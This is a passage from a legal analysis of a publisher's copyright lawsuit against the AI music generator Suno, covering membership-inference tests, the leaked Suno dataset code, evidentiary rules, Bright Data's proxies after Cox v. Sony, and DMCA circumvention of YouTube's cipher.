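Full access to the model helps somewhat. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Membership Inference Attack Against Music Diffusion Models via Generative Manifold Perturbation*, tested models that generate music by removing noise. They disturbed the process partway through and measured how large a disturbance it took to make the result noticeably worse. Clips from the training data withstood slightly larger disturbances than other clips. The test identified between 13 and 20 percent of the training clips while wrongly flagging one percent of the others.

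Suppose Reservoir had a test that flagged 15 percent of the songs in the training data and wrongly flagged one percent of the songs outside it, and suppose half of its 1,050 songs were really in the data. The test would correctly flag about 79 songs and wrongly flag about five. About 94 percent of the flagged songs would be in the data, so a flag would be useful evidence. But the test would miss about 446 songs that Suno had used. If it didn't flag a song, the chance that the song was in the data would fall only from 50 percent to 46 percent.

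Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) report far better results in *Auditing Training Data in Generative Music Models via Black-Box Membership Inference*, without access to the inside of the model. They wrote a description of a track, had the model generate music from it, and trained a classifier to judge from the pair whether the original had been in the training data. Their best version was right 98.6 percent of the time on the model Stable Audio Open, with 1.9 percent false positives and 1.0 percent false negatives.

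A major weakness of the experiment is that the tracks from the training data were ordinary recordings, about a thousand for each of three models, while the comparison tracks came from another AI music generator. The classifier may partly have learned to tell ordinary recordings from AI-made ones. Consistent with this, it did best with software that picks up fine acoustic detail. With software meant to capture tonal structure, it wrongly flagged between 20 and 30 percent of the comparison tracks. The researchers acknowledge that the choice of comparison tracks may explain part of what the classifier learned. Reservoir would need a test that can separate real songs Suno used from real songs it didn't, and this experiment hasn't shown that the classifier can do so.

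Testing a whole catalogue at once is more promising. Proboszcz and colleagues combined the weak signals from many clips and tested whether the group scored higher than a comparison group. They needed 20 clips to get a clear result for TANGO, 300 for AudioLDM2 and 900 for the most resistant model. Few songwriters have that much material. Reservoir's list has 1,050 songs, each long enough to supply several clips, although clips from the same song would not be fully independent evidence.

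The comparison group is hard to assemble because it must consist of similar music that Suno did not use. If Suno took essentially all the decent music online, there may be very little left. Songs released after the training ended would qualify, but they sound different from a 1960s folk record, and the test might detect that difference rather than whether Suno trained on the record. Reservoir may own unreleased demos by some of its writers, which Suno is very unlikely to have found, but demos also tend to sound different from finished records.

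Even a clear result would apply to the songs as a group and wouldn't show which ones Suno had used. Reservoir has to prove its case song by song, so it will probably need to search Suno's files.

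## What does the leaked Suno code show, and can a court use it?

Some information from Suno's files is already public because a hacker broke into the company's systems in November 2025. The hacker, ellie.191, shared source code and customer data with 404 Media, which published *Hack Reveals Suno AI Music Generator Scraped YouTube, Deezer, and Genius* on 15 July 2026. The hacker said malware had captured a Suno employee's login details. The hacker claimed no particular motive, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno scraped YouTube, Deezer to train AI, hacked code reveals*.

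The breach also exposed data about Suno's users. 404 Media first reported that the hacker had information on hundreds of thousands of them. Five days later, Have I Been Pwned, a website where people can check whether their details have leaked, added a copy of the data with 55.3 million email addresses. Its *Suno Data Breach* (2026) also lists tens of thousands of payment records with names, addresses and partial card details.

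Suno told 404 Media that it had discovered "a limited security incident" in November 2025 and quickly contained it. The company said that the hacker got no sensitive personal information and that privacy law did not require it to notify users individually. It also said the incident "primarily involved outdated source code that is no longer in use at Suno", which comes close to confirming that the leaked code is real. Even if the code is outdated, Suno could still be using the recordings it collected or the models trained on them.

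### The datasets

Programmers often leave comments in source code, which are notes for other programmers that the computer ignores. The leaked code appears to date from 2023 and 2024, and the comments in one file give the number of hours of audio in nine datasets, as 404 Media reported:

| Name in the code | Hours | Apparent source |
|---|---:|---|
| ytm_tagged | 152,162 | Probably YouTube Music |
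| youtube_music | 113,879 | YouTube Music |
| pond5_music | 62,117 | Pond5, a stock music library |
| imslp | 19,514 | International Music Score Library Project, mostly classical music |
| genius_hq | 17,615 | Genius, a lyrics website |
| deezer | 12,287 | Deezer, a streaming service |
| jamendo | 3,726 | Jamendo, a platform for independent musicians |
| free sound | 410 | Freesound, a library of shared sounds |
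| musescore_lyrics | 103 | MuseScore, a sheet music website |
| **Total** | **381,813** | |

The total would take more than 43 years to play if nothing appears twice. But some of it may well appear twice, because the two largest datasets both seem to come from YouTube Music, and ytm_tagged could be a labelled collection that includes some or all of youtube_music. If ytm_tagged includes all of youtube_music, the total falls to about 268,000 hours, or roughly 31 years.

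Another file recorded 2,013,545 clips in the youtube_music dataset. The dataset's 113,879 hours of audio would average about three minutes and 24 seconds per clip, the length of an ordinary song. Suno therefore seems to have saved whole tracks from YouTube Music, although the two figures come from different files and may date from different times. At the same average length, all nine datasets together would hold fewer than seven million tracks. Suno has admitted training on tens of millions of recordings, so the comments probably leave out much of what it used.

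A separate lawsuit supports the Jamendo figure. Jamendo sued Suno on 29 June, about two weeks before 404 Media's report, over a dataset of roughly 55,600 tracks. Those tracks would fill 3,726 hours if they averaged about four minutes each, which is a plausible length.

The Genius entry is harder to explain because Genius doesn't host songs, though Apple Music subscribers can play them through its site. 404 Media could not tell from the files how Suno collected material from sites other than YouTube. Suno may have matched lyrics from Genius with recordings from elsewhere.

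The Deezer data is similarly ambiguous. Music Business Worldwide points out that Deezer and Pond5 charge for access, whereas Suno has said it respected paywalls. But Deezer also offers free 30-second previews, and it's unclear from the reports whether the 12,287 hours are about 217,000 full songs or nearly 1.5 million previews.

Other code searched YouTube for a cappella versions of songs, apparently so that Suno could get voices without instruments. These versions would still interest a publisher, because they contain the song's melody and lyrics. The code also indicated that Suno used Bright Data's proxies to scrape YouTube.

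Suno also tried to collect speech by downloading about a million hours of podcast audio. It used a service called PodcastIndex to compile a list of about 420,000 podcasts, each with at least five half-hour episodes. Suno may have planned to download five half-hour episodes from each podcast, which would come to 1.05 million hours. The reports describe an attempt, so Suno may have obtained much less.

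### What the leak shows about Reservoir's songs

Reservoir's complaint cites 404 Media's report to support its allegation that Suno scraped "millions of songs and lyrics" from YouTube Music, Deezer and Genius. It also alleges that a YouTube Music program in the code saved 2,057,486 artist records, according to Music Business Worldwide. These "records" are presumably database entries about artists, not recordings. A list of two million artists would almost certainly include Joni Mitchell, but an entry for her wouldn't show that Suno downloaded "Big Yellow Taxi".

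The number of artist records is close to the number of clips in youtube_music, which would mean about one clip per artist. Most artists on a streaming service have several songs, so Suno had probably downloaded music by only some of the artists on its list when someone recorded the clip count.

The press accounts of the leak don't name any Reservoir song as part of Suno's datasets. But Nialler9's *Suno hack alleges the AI music generator scraped Youtube, Deezer, podcasts* reports that the producer Kenny Beats reacted to the news by referring to a Suno dataset "that contained 22 of my songs". He may have found the songs somewhere other than the leak, perhaps in the datasets that *The Atlantic* had made searchable the month before.

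For an obscure song, the leaked figures are weaker evidence than Suno's broad description of its training data in 2024. The two YouTube Music datasets would hold at most about 4.7 million tracks of average length. YouTube Music advertises more than 100 million songs, so if Suno had chosen at random, any given song would have had less than a five percent chance of being included. Suno probably didn't choose at random. A program that started with popular artists would have been much more likely to pick up "Ring of Fire", but Reservoir can't assume the same for all 1,050 songs.

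Gerencia, whose lawyers also represent Reservoir, had the same problem. It quotes the leaked figures for youtube_music with confidence, but pleads "upon information and belief" that Suno took Gerencia's own songs from YouTube, Deezer and other services. The phrase means that the plaintiff believes something but doesn't know it first-hand.

The reports also don't connect any dataset to a model that Suno released. The code could relate to any version from the 2023 beta to v4. One comment, "non-music will be filtered out", describes a step Suno planned before training, and the hours in the table could have been counted before or after it. Suno could also argue that a programmer's note was only an estimate.

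The code might also help date the copying, which matters for the three-year limit. Programmers usually keep code in a system that records who changed each line and when. If that history survives, it could show when someone wrote that youtube_music had reached 113,879 hours, and Suno must have downloaded the audio by that date.

Suno has mostly repeated its earlier position in response to the leak. It told 404 Media that its models had trained on "publicly available music files and related metadata" from third-party websites. The blog post *Suno Hack and Audio Scraping* quotes more of the statement, in which Suno said it deliberately does not use artist names as a category of training metadata. That could be true even if Suno collected two million artist records, because it could have used the names to find songs and left them out of training. Suno did not dispute any of the dataset figures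 in the published parts of its statement.

### Stolen documents in civil cases

Under the exclusionary rule, American courts sometimes exclude evidence from criminal trials because the police obtained it illegally. The rule's main purpose is to deter police misconduct, so it has little bearing on a theft by a private person. In *Burdeau v. McDowell* (1921), private individuals had forced open a man's safes and desk, and some of his papers later reached the Justice Department. The Supreme Court let the government keep the papers because no official had taken part in the wrongdoing. In *United States v. Janis* (1976), the court noted that it had never used the rule to exclude evidence from a civil case.

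No general federal rule bars a party in a civil case from using a document just because somebody stole it. Congress has made some narrower rules, such as the wiretap law's ban on using illegally intercepted phone calls in court, but that ban doesn't cover source code copied from a company's systems.

Judges can still punish a party that improperly takes its opponent's documents. In *Xyngular v. Schenkel* (2018), the federal appeals court in Denver upheld the dismissal of a shareholder's claims because he had secretly obtained internal company documents before the litigation began, through someone with access to the network. Suno would have a strong argument for sanctions if Reservoir had arranged the hack. The published accounts give no sign that it did, and the hacker's stated motive is evidence against it.

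A judge may refuse to allow stolen documents even when the plaintiffs had nothing to do with the theft. In 2016, customers of the dating site Ashley Madison were suing its owner over a data breach, and a federal judge in Missouri refused to let them use internal documents that the hackers had posted online. The judge thought that letting the plaintiffs benefit from the hackers' work, outside the ordinary process of discovery, would taint the case.

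This is probably Suno's best precedent for keeping the leak out of the case, but one trial judge's ruling in Missouri doesn't bind a judge in San Francisco. The documents in that case also included emails between a company and its lawyers, which courts protect much more strongly than programmers' comments. Suno could still cite the ruling in asking the judge to strike the passages about the leak from Reservoir's complaint.

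If the judge leaves those passages in, Reservoir can use them against a motion to dismiss without producing admissible evidence. When deciding such a motion, the judge generally assumes that the factual allegations are true and asks whether they would add up to a valid claim. Round Hill's complaint against Suno and Bright Data also draws on the leaked youtube_music figures, according to Music Business Worldwide's *5 things to know about Round Hill's Suno and Anthropic lawsuits*.

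Reservoir's lawyers may have had another reason to rely on the news report instead of the files. Under federal trade secrets law, acquiring a trade secret can be unlawful if you know someone obtained it improperly. A lawyer who downloaded Suno's stolen code could give Suno grounds to sue, but anyone can read the article.

### Could the leaked files be evidence at trial?

At summary judgment or trial, Reservoir would need evidence that the court can admit, and a news article won't be enough. It would have to address whether the files are genuine and whether what people wrote in them counts as hearsay.

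Under Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, whoever offers a document must produce enough evidence for a jury to find that it is what they say it is. This is not a high standard. Suno's remark about outdated source code and the match with the size of Jamendo's dataset would both help, but neither shows that the hacker left every file unchanged. Someone could alter a figure in a comment in seconds, and an anonymous hacker is unlikely to testify that the copy is genuine.

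The most convincing way to authenticate the leaked files would be to compare them with Suno's own. Many code-storage systems give every saved version a fingerprint calculated from its contents, so even a small change produces a different one. If the hacker copied those fingerprints along with the code, an expert could quickly tell whether the files match. But if Reservoir had Suno's files, it could use them instead of the leaked ones.

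Hearsay is a statement made outside court that someone offers to prove it is true. Courts normally exclude it because the other side can't cross-examine the person who made it. A comment about "113,879 hours of youtube_music" would be such a statement if Reservoir used it to prove how much audio Suno had.

But under an exception in Rule 801(d)(2)(D), a company's opponent can use what an employee said about a matter within the scope of their job while they worked there. A Suno engineer's note about Suno's datasets fits this description well. Reservoir might not need to identify the engineer if the file and its context made clear that someone working for Suno wrote it.

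Software may have generated some of the figures. In *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015), the Ninth Circuit held that a map marker and coordinates generated by Google Earth were not hearsay, because hearsay requires a statement by a person and a machine had produced them. If Suno's software counted the 2,013,545 clips and wrote the number into the file, Reservoir could make the same argument, but it would still have to show that the software counted correctly.

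The exception for employees doesn't cover 404 Media's article, which is the journalist's statement about what the files contain and so adds another layer of hearsay. The Ninth Circuit dealt with a similar problem in *Larez v. City of Los Angeles* (1991), where the plaintiffs had used newspaper quotations from the city's police chief, Daryl Gates. The plaintiffs could use Gates's own words because he was a defendant. But the newspapers' accounts of those words were hearsay, and the court said that the plaintiffs should have called the reporters to testify.

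Reservoir could ask the court to order 404 Media to hand over its copy of the code, but the request would probably fail because Suno is an obvious alternative source. In *Shoen v. Shoen* (1995), the Ninth Circuit protected an author's unpublished interviews and held that civil litigants seeking even non-confidential material from a journalist must first exhaust all reasonable alternative sources. They must also show that the material is clearly relevant to an important issue and doesn't merely repeat other evidence.

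### Getting the same information from Suno

Discovery should give Reservoir a better version of everything in the leak, and the leaked dataset names make it easier to request. Reservoir can ask Suno for the contents of youtube_music, ytm_tagged, genius_hq and deezer instead of requesting all training data and arguing about what that means. It can also ask for the list of files in each dataset, which might give titles, artists and web addresses. The published reports don't include these lists, which could help Reservoir connect a dataset to a particular song.

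Documents from discovery are also easier to use at trial. In *Maljack Productions v. GoodTimes Home Video* (1996), a copyright case about a John Wayne film, the Ninth Circuit accepted documents as authentic because the opposing party had produced them. Suno would have difficulty claiming that files it produced in discovery were fake.

Reservoir can also ask Suno to admit specific facts in writing, such as that it had a dataset called youtube_music with at least 113,879 hours of audio. Under Rule 36 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, Suno would normally have 30 days to respond. If Suno denied a fact and Reservoir later proved it, the court could make Suno pay the cost of proving it.

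Suno will want to keep the material confidential, and the court will probably agree. A protective order limits who may see sensitive documents and what they may do with them. The San Francisco court publishes a model order for cases involving source code, which lets the other side's lawyers and experts inspect the code on a secured computer with no internet access. The parties in the labels' case submitted rules for inspecting source code in January 2025 and filed a new protective order that December, according to Dynamoi's *AI music copyright cases timeline*.

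Reservoir might save time by getting documents that Suno has already given the labels. In *Foltz v. State Farm* (2003), the Ninth Circuit strongly favoured sharing discovery material with litigants in related cases to avoid duplicate work. But the protective order in the labels' case comes from a court in Massachusetts, which doesn't have to follow Ninth Circuit decisions. Reservoir would have to ask that court to change the order, and Suno would probably object.

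The leaked copy could matter much more if Suno no longer has the originals. Suno described the code as out of use but may still have it, and the labels' lawsuit has required Suno to preserve relevant evidence since at least June 2024. If files are missing anyway, Rule 1004 allows other evidence of their contents unless the party offering it destroyed the originals in bad faith. Reservoir could then offer the hacker's copy if it could get one lawfully and show that it was genuine. If Suno had destroyed the files to keep them from its opponents, the judge could tell the jury to presume that they were unfavorable to Suno.

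## What part do Bright Data's proxies play, and why is Bright Data not a defendant?

The leaked code also connects Suno with Bright Data, an Israeli company that sells tools for collecting data from websites. Reservoir alleges that Suno used Bright Data's proxies to take songs and lyrics, but it has sued only Suno. Two other music companies with the same lawyers sued both firms in August 2026, then dropped Bright Data without giving a reason two days before Reservoir filed. One likely factor is a March 2026 Supreme Court decision that made it much harder to hold a supplier liable for its customers' copying, though that probably isn't the whole explanation.

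### What Bright Data sells

Websites often count the requests from each internet address and block any address that makes too many. A company using a single address to download the two million clips in Suno's youtube_music dataset within a month would have to fetch about 47 clips a minute, day and night. If a proxy network spread the work over 10,000 addresses, each would fetch about seven clips a day, which looks much more like ordinary listening.

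Bright Data, called Luminati until 2021, rents out access to such addresses. Some belong to computers in data centres and others to household internet connections, whose traffic is harder to tell apart from that of normal visitors. According to Gerencia 360 Music, the company also sells a "Web Unlocker", which gets past CAPTCHAs (the puzzles that websites use to tell people from programs) and other checks for bots. Its "Scraping Browser" opens pages in a browser that software controls. Customers can also buy datasets that Bright Data has already collected instead of scraping the data themselves.

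These services have many lawful uses. A retailer can use them to compare its rivals' prices, and an advertiser can use them to check how its adverts appear in another country. Meta used to pay Bright Data to collect data from shopping sites. Round Hill put Bright Data's 2025 revenue at more than $300 million, but Music Business Worldwide noted that the report Round Hill cited gives that figure as an annualized rate.

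### What connects it to Suno

The public evidence is 404 Media's reading of the leaked code, which connected the proxies only with YouTube, as Music Business Worldwide reported.

Reservoir's allegation is broader. It cites the same report in alleging that Suno also used the proxies on Deezer and Genius, according to Music Business Worldwide. Reservoir also alleges that Suno used Bright Data's unblocking tools to get past logins, paywalls and bot defences, and that these tools dropped the songs' ownership details, according to PayAuthors. The published accounts of the leak don't mention those tools. This second allegation may rest on what Bright Data advertises, but a customer can rent proxies without buying its other products.

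Gerencia also had to guess at how the two companies worked together, alleging that either Suno or Bright Data, acting for Suno, had extracted its songs. A company that copies songs itself can be liable for direct infringement, while one that only supplies the equipment can be liable only for its part in someone else's infringement. Gerencia brought its direct infringement count against Suno alone. It inferred Bright Data's knowledge of the alleged infringement partly from the company's dealings with AI developers, and cited no message or contract between Bright Data and Suno.

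Bright Data's records could fill some of these gaps. Proxy companies often charge by the amount of data they carry. At 128 kilobits a second, a common rate for streamed audio, the 113,879 hours in youtube_music would come to about 6.6 terabytes. Bills for that much traffic would suggest that Suno sent the audio itself through the proxies, while much smaller bills would suggest that it used them for only part of the work. The bills wouldn't show whether Suno had downloaded "Ring of Fire", but a log of the pages customers visited might, if Bright Data kept one.

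Reservoir doesn't need the proxies to prove its main claim. If Suno copied a song without permission or a legal excuse, it infringed the copyright whichever IP address the request came from. The proxies could help show willfulness, since Reservoir can argue that Suno used them to hide what it was doing. Suno could answer that businesses routinely use proxies to get around traffic limits, and that YouTube's limits have nothing to do with who owns a song. Whether getting around those limits violates section 1201 is a separate question.

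### Bright Data's position and its wins against Meta and X

Bright Data responded to Gerencia's suit by saying that it "provides access to publicly available information on the open internet" and that such access is "legally recognized and well established". It had issued the same statement about Round Hill's suit, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno and Bright Data sued again by 'Blurred Lines' lawyer Richard Busch* (2026). In the quoted statement, the company did not say whether Suno was a customer.

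Bright Data has some reason for its confidence, because in 2024 it won rulings against Meta and X, formerly Twitter, in the court where Reservoir is now suing Suno.

Meta claimed that Bright Data had broken Facebook's and Instagram's terms by scraping the two sites. In January 2024, Judge Edward Chen ruled for Bright Data on that claim. He read the terms as rules for people using their accounts, so they didn't stop Bright Data from collecting public pages while logged out. Meta had no evidence that Bright Data had scraped while logged in. It dropped the rest of its case in February.

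X's terms prohibited scraping more clearly, but Judge William Alsup dismissed X's complaint in May 2024, partly because X had not adequately alleged that the scraping harmed its servers. He rejected its claims about the copying and sale of posts because of pre-emption, the principle that federal law overrides conflicting state law. X's users own the copyright in what they post, and X has only a non-exclusive licence. If X could use state contract law to forbid copying or charge for it, X would gain something like a copyright in other people's material.

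Gerencia describes both decisions as findings that Bright Data had not breached the websites' terms. This description fits Chen's ruling but leaves out Alsup's main reason.

Neither decision gives Bright Data or Suno much protection against a music publisher. Meta and X were trying to control material that mostly belonged to their users, whereas Reservoir says it owns or exclusively controls the songs. Its claims also arise under federal copyright law, so federal law doesn't displace them. Alsup's reasoning arguably helps Reservoir, because it leaves copyright owners the power to object to copying. Material that is "publicly available," in Bright Data's phrase, can still be under copyright, as "Both Sides Now" is even though anyone can listen to it on YouTube.

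### The suits that named Bright Data

Round Hill sued Suno and Bright Data on 17 August, and Gerencia sued them on 31 August. Gerencia's was the second AI copyright suit against Bright Data, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Suno sued again. This time by Gerencia 360 Music* (2026). Both plaintiffs accused Bright Data of contributory infringement, which means helping or encouraging someone else to infringe in a way that makes the helper liable too. On this count, Round Hill sought up to $75 million from Bright Data for 500 songs, and Gerencia sought up to $66.6 million for 444 works.

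On 19 October, both plaintiffs filed one-page notices dropping Bright Data and its American subsidiary, according to PayAuthors' *Round Hill Music and Gerencia 360 Music drop web-scraping company Bright Data* (2026). They gave no reason and mentioned no settlement. Their claims against Suno continue before Judge Rita Lin.

The plaintiffs didn't need Lin's permission, because a plaintiff can drop a defendant by notice until that defendant answers the complaint or moves for summary judgment. They withdrew the claims without prejudice, so they can sue Bright Data again. If they sued and then dropped Bright Data a second time, the court would normally treat the second withdrawal as a final ruling against them.

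Reservoir filed on 21 October with Bright Data in its allegations but not among the defendants.

### What *Cox v. Sony* changed

For years, the Ninth Circuit's test for contributory infringement was fairly favorable to copyright owners. A company could be liable if it knew about another party's infringement and materially contributed to it. An online service could also be liable if it knew that specific infringing material was on its system and failed to take simple steps against it.

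The U.S. Supreme Court changed the law on 25 March 2026 in *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026). Cox provides internet access to about six million subscribers. Over roughly two years, a company working for the record industry sent it 163,148 notices about piracy on its subscribers' connections. Sony pointed out that in that time Cox had cut off only 32 subscribers for infringement but hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. A jury awarded Sony and the other music companies $1 billion.

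The Supreme Court ruled for Cox. Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for seven justices, held that a service provider is liable for a user's infringement only if it intended people to use the service to infringe. A copyright owner can prove this intent in only two ways:

- **Inducement.** The provider actively encouraged infringement, as the file-sharing companies in *MGM v. Grokster* (2005) did when they promoted their software as a way to get copyrighted music.
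- **A service tailored to infringement.** The service has no substantial or commercially significant lawful use. Sony's own Betamax video recorder escaped liability in 1984 because people could lawfully use it to record a programme and watch it later.

Knowing that some customers infringe is not enough to make a company liable for their infringement. The other two justices agreed that Cox should win but did not join Thomas's opinion. Ochoa (2026) concluded in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* that the majority had apparently rejected the test based on knowledge and material contribution.

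Gerencia nevertheless relied on that test five months later. Its complaint calls the test "well established" and never mentions *Cox*. It also cites an October 2025 ruling that let music publishers pursue a contributory claim against Anthropic. Those publishers dropped that claim after *Cox*, according to AI Musicpreneur.

### Could the claim against Bright Data have survived?

Some of Gerencia's allegations do fit the new rules. It alleged that the services Bright Data supplied to Suno "are only good for copyright infringement", which is close to the test for a tailored service. But proxies, much like Cox's internet connections, have uses that don't infringe copyright. They can collect prices as easily as songs, and Gerencia itself contrasts copying music with gathering public information that nobody has copyrighted.

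Bright Data's advertising is better evidence for the plaintiffs. Gerencia quotes the slogan "One API call. Any website. Zero blocks." and describes an offer of audio tracks, separated from online videos, that Bright Data recommends for training AI. Arnold & Porter's *Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Copyright Liability in Cox* (2026) points out that copyright owners can still use a company's marketing, product design and internal messages to prove intent. But the slogan encourages scraping, which isn't always infringement. The audio offer comes closer to encouraging infringement, but Gerencia describes it as a product for speech recognition and AI models that work with sound, and doesn't show that Suno bought it.

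A ruling against the chipmaker Nvidia gives the plaintiffs their best argument. A group of authors alleged that Nvidia gave customers small programs, called scripts, that downloaded a dataset containing pirated books. Nvidia compared its AI development software to Cox's internet service. On 5 May 2026 the San Francisco federal court let the claim continue because the scripts plausibly had no lawful use, whatever the rest of the software could do, according to Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz's *How Courts Are Starting to Apply Cox* (2026).

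The authors had argued that *Cox* made little difference in the Ninth Circuit, at least in their case. *Nazemian Supplemental brief re Cox Communications* (2026) cites a 2007 decision in which the Ninth Circuit had already refused to hold Visa liable for processing payments to websites that sold infringing images.

The published accounts of the leak describe only proxies from Bright Data, which a judge would probably see as a general-purpose service. A publisher could use the Nvidia ruling against Bright Data if the company had built Suno a music scraper or sold it a dataset of copyrighted songs.

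The same law firm describes another case that survived *Cox*. In that case, a photographer who had sent Twitter more than 100 notices about particular images alleged that Twitter did nothing. Gerencia doesn't allege that anyone sent Bright Data notices about its songs.

### Why the plaintiffs may have dropped it

Any explanation for Bright Data's absence from the suit is inference, but the *Cox* decision is a good candidate. Other major music companies cited it in April 2026 when they dropped a piracy suit against the internet provider Verizon, according to Media Confidential's *Music Publishers Drop Verizon Copyright Lawsuit* (2026).

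The timing also fits this explanation, because Round Hill dropped Bright Data nine weeks after suing it, about when a response would have been due if the American subsidiary had waived formal delivery of the complaint. Bright Data's lawyers may have been about to ask the judge to dismiss the claims, and they would almost certainly have relied on *Cox*.

But Round Hill sued five months after the decision, and its lawyers named Bright Data anyway. They may have hoped that the "only good for copyright infringement" allegation would be enough, then changed their minds.

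*Cox* also doesn't readily explain why the plaintiffs gave up their DMCA claims against Bright Data, which rest on a separate statutory ban on some tools for getting round access controls. Banner Witcoff's *The Supreme Court Clarifies Intent Is the Touchstone for Contributory Copyright Liability* (2026) describes another case in which the recording industry's trade body argues that *Cox* has no bearing on such claims, while its opponent, the stream-ripping service Yout, says the ruling's test for tailored services is relevant.

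Reservoir may have left Bright Data out partly because of money. Gerencia sought $66.6 million from Suno and the same amount from Bright Data for the same 444 works. But when two defendants are jointly liable for infringing a work, the law allows only one statutory award between them, so suing Bright Data would not have doubled the total. An extra defendant is useful if the main one can't pay, but Suno had raised more than $400 million in June. Including Bright Data would have meant another set of lawyers and an early fight over *Cox*.

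Bright Data may also have made a private deal with the plaintiffs, perhaps to hand over records about Suno, though no public document points to one. Plaintiffs who settle usually give up the right to sue again. These plaintiffs did not, but they might keep that right until they had seen the records.

Difficulty in suing an Israeli company in California is a less likely reason. Alsup had already found that Bright Data did enough business in the state for X to sue it there, and Gerencia quoted that ruling in its complaint.

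Reservoir could still ask to add Bright Data to its case. If the three-year limit began when 404 Media revealed the connection on 15 July 2026, Reservoir would have until July 2029 to bring a claim. Meanwhile, it can seek Bright Data's records about Suno through a subpoena, a legal demand for evidence. Using a subpoena should be easier with the American subsidiary than with the parent company in Israel.

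## Did Suno break the law by getting round technical barriers and dropping song credits?

One of Reservoir's two DMCA counts accuses Suno of getting round technical barriers to collect the songs, and the other accuses it of dropping their credits. The circumvention count is probably stronger. Suno has admitted using YT-DLP to take audio from YouTube, so the main dispute is whether the law forbids getting round the kind of protection YouTube uses. American courts haven't settled that. On the credits count, Reservoir must also prove Suno's state of mind, which is often difficult.

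### Controlling access and controlling copying

The DMCA separates technical measures that control access to a work from those that control copying. A password on a film website controls access, while an e-book program controls copying if it shows the pages but disables printing. Section 1201 bans the sale of tools for defeating either kind, but it bans getting round a measure only if the measure controls access.

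Congress left this gap because someone who defeats a copy control to make an unlawful copy is already liable for infringement, and someone whose copy is fair use shouldn't be liable at all. Nvidia has made this argument against YouTubers who sued it for downloading videos to train AI, according to Law360's *Ted Entertainment, Inc. et al v. Nvidia Corporation*.

Reservoir's claim over YouTube could depend on whether the site's encryption controls access to songs or only copying. If it only controls copying, Suno did not violate section 1201 by getting round it, no matter how many songs it took.

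Under the statute, a technical measure controls access if it ordinarily "requires the application of information, or a process or a treatment," with the copyright owner's authority, to gain access to the work. Circumvention includes decrypting the work, or bypassing or disabling the measure, without that authority.

### How the rolling cipher works

*Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs’ First Motion to Amend the Complaint* (Saylor, 2026) summarises the labels' account of how YouTube protects its videos. Each video has two web addresses, a visible one for the page and a hidden one for the file that holds the sound and pictures. YouTube encrypts the file's address with a "rolling cipher", so called because YouTube periodically changes the encryption method.

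When someone opens the page for "Big Yellow Taxi", YouTube sends the browser a player program along with the scrambled information. The program unscrambles it, requests the file and plays the song. YT-DLP can fetch the same page, work out from the player program how to unscramble the information, and save the file. It doesn't need a stolen password, because YouTube sends the necessary code to every visitor.

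The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, relied on this in 2020 to defend YT-DL, the program YT-DLP is based on. The record industry's trade body, the RIAA, had persuaded the code-sharing site GitHub to take YT-DL down. The EFF wrote that YT-DL did much the same as a web browser, and GitHub restored it. The record companies answer that YouTube gives visitors the code so that its player can play the song, not so that other programs can save it.

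### "Abiding by paywalls"

Reservoir's allegations about logins, paywalls and bot defences go beyond YouTube. Rijo reports that Reservoir's complaint lists Spotify, Apple Music, YouTube, Amazon Music, SoundCloud and Tidal as licensed outlets for its songs. Reservoir says they all require an account, a subscription or other credentials. That is an overstatement for YouTube, where anyone can play most videos without an account.

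Reservoir disputes Suno's 2024 statement that it gathered its data while "abiding by paywalls, password protections, and the like". But Suno could have respected every paywall and password and still have ripped songs from YouTube, because the free videos have neither. The parties disagree about whether the cipher counts as a similar protection.

The allegations about logins and paywalls are harder to reconcile with Suno's statement, and there is less public evidence for them. The Deezer audio listed in the leaked code could be free previews, and the published accounts of the complaint don't describe a particular login or paywall that Suno got past.

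Even proof that Suno logged in to a streaming service might not be enough to show circumvention. In *I.M.S. v. Berkshire* (2004), a New York case that Saylor discusses, a company had entered a rival's website with a password issued to somebody else. The judge found no circumvention because the company had used the password in the ordinary way, though without permission. If a Suno engineer opened a Deezer account and signed in, Suno may have broken Deezer's terms without violating section 1201. Reservoir would have a better claim if the songs were encrypted and Suno decrypted them to save copies.

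### The ruling in the labels' case

In May 2025, Suno told the labels, in reply to a written question, that it had downloaded audio files from YouTube. The labels asked that September to add a circumvention claim, according to Bloomberg Law's *Record Labels Ask to Add ‘Stream Ripping’ Claim in AI Music Suit* (2025). Suno objected two weeks later that the labels were conflating "accessing" songs with "copying" them, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Song Generator Objects to Labels’ Request to Add Piracy Claim* (2025). Suno argued that YouTube's cipher can only be a copy control because anyone can hear the songs there for free.

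Saylor let the labels add the claim on 18 August 2026. He was deciding only whether their allegations, if true, would amount to a violation. He drew on three lines of earlier cases.

In the first, courts found that a measure can control access even though many people have an authorised way in. VidAngel, which streamed censored versions of Hollywood films, used a third-party program to decrypt DVDs. It argued that the encryption didn't control access, since anyone could watch the discs on a licensed player. The Ninth Circuit rejected this argument in *Disney v. VidAngel* (2017), because permission to watch a disc that way did not include permission to decrypt it by other means.

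The second line of cases helps defendants. In *Lexmark v. Static Control* (2004), the federal appeals court in Cincinnati considered a printer that checked whether its toner cartridge was genuine. Lexmark said the check controlled access to the printer's software, but anyone who bought the printer could read the software directly from its memory. The court compared this to locking the back door of a house whose front door has no lock.

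Saylor took a further principle from *I.M.S.* and similar cases, that using the authorised process without permission isn't circumvention.

He found it reasonable to infer that YouTube's own player has to decrypt the file address before it can play a song. If so, everyone who listens on YouTube goes through the cipher, and the site offers no unprotected route to the songs. He didn't think it mattered that listening is free. On Suno's reasoning, he wrote, DVD encryption would stop being an access control if the studios gave away a licensed player with every disc.

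He put off deciding how the YouTube player works and what YT-DL and YT-DLP do. The tools might use a key that YouTube has issued, bypass the cipher altogether, or do something in between. If they only use an issued key, Suno might not have circumvented anything.

That second question gives Suno its best chance of distinguishing the DVD cases. The studios gave decryption keys only to licensed manufacturers, while YouTube sends its unscrambling code to every browser. Reservoir can reply that YouTube authorises only its own player to use the code. Both arguments seem plausible to me on the statute's wording, and the answer may depend on technical details that no court has yet examined.

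Suno might also look for an unprotected route to the songs, like the one in *Lexmark*. If some of YouTube's own apps received unscrambled file addresses, and YT-DLP requested songs the same way those apps did, Suno may have obtained some songs without having to get past the cipher. Its download logs and the version of YT-DLP it used could show whether this happened.

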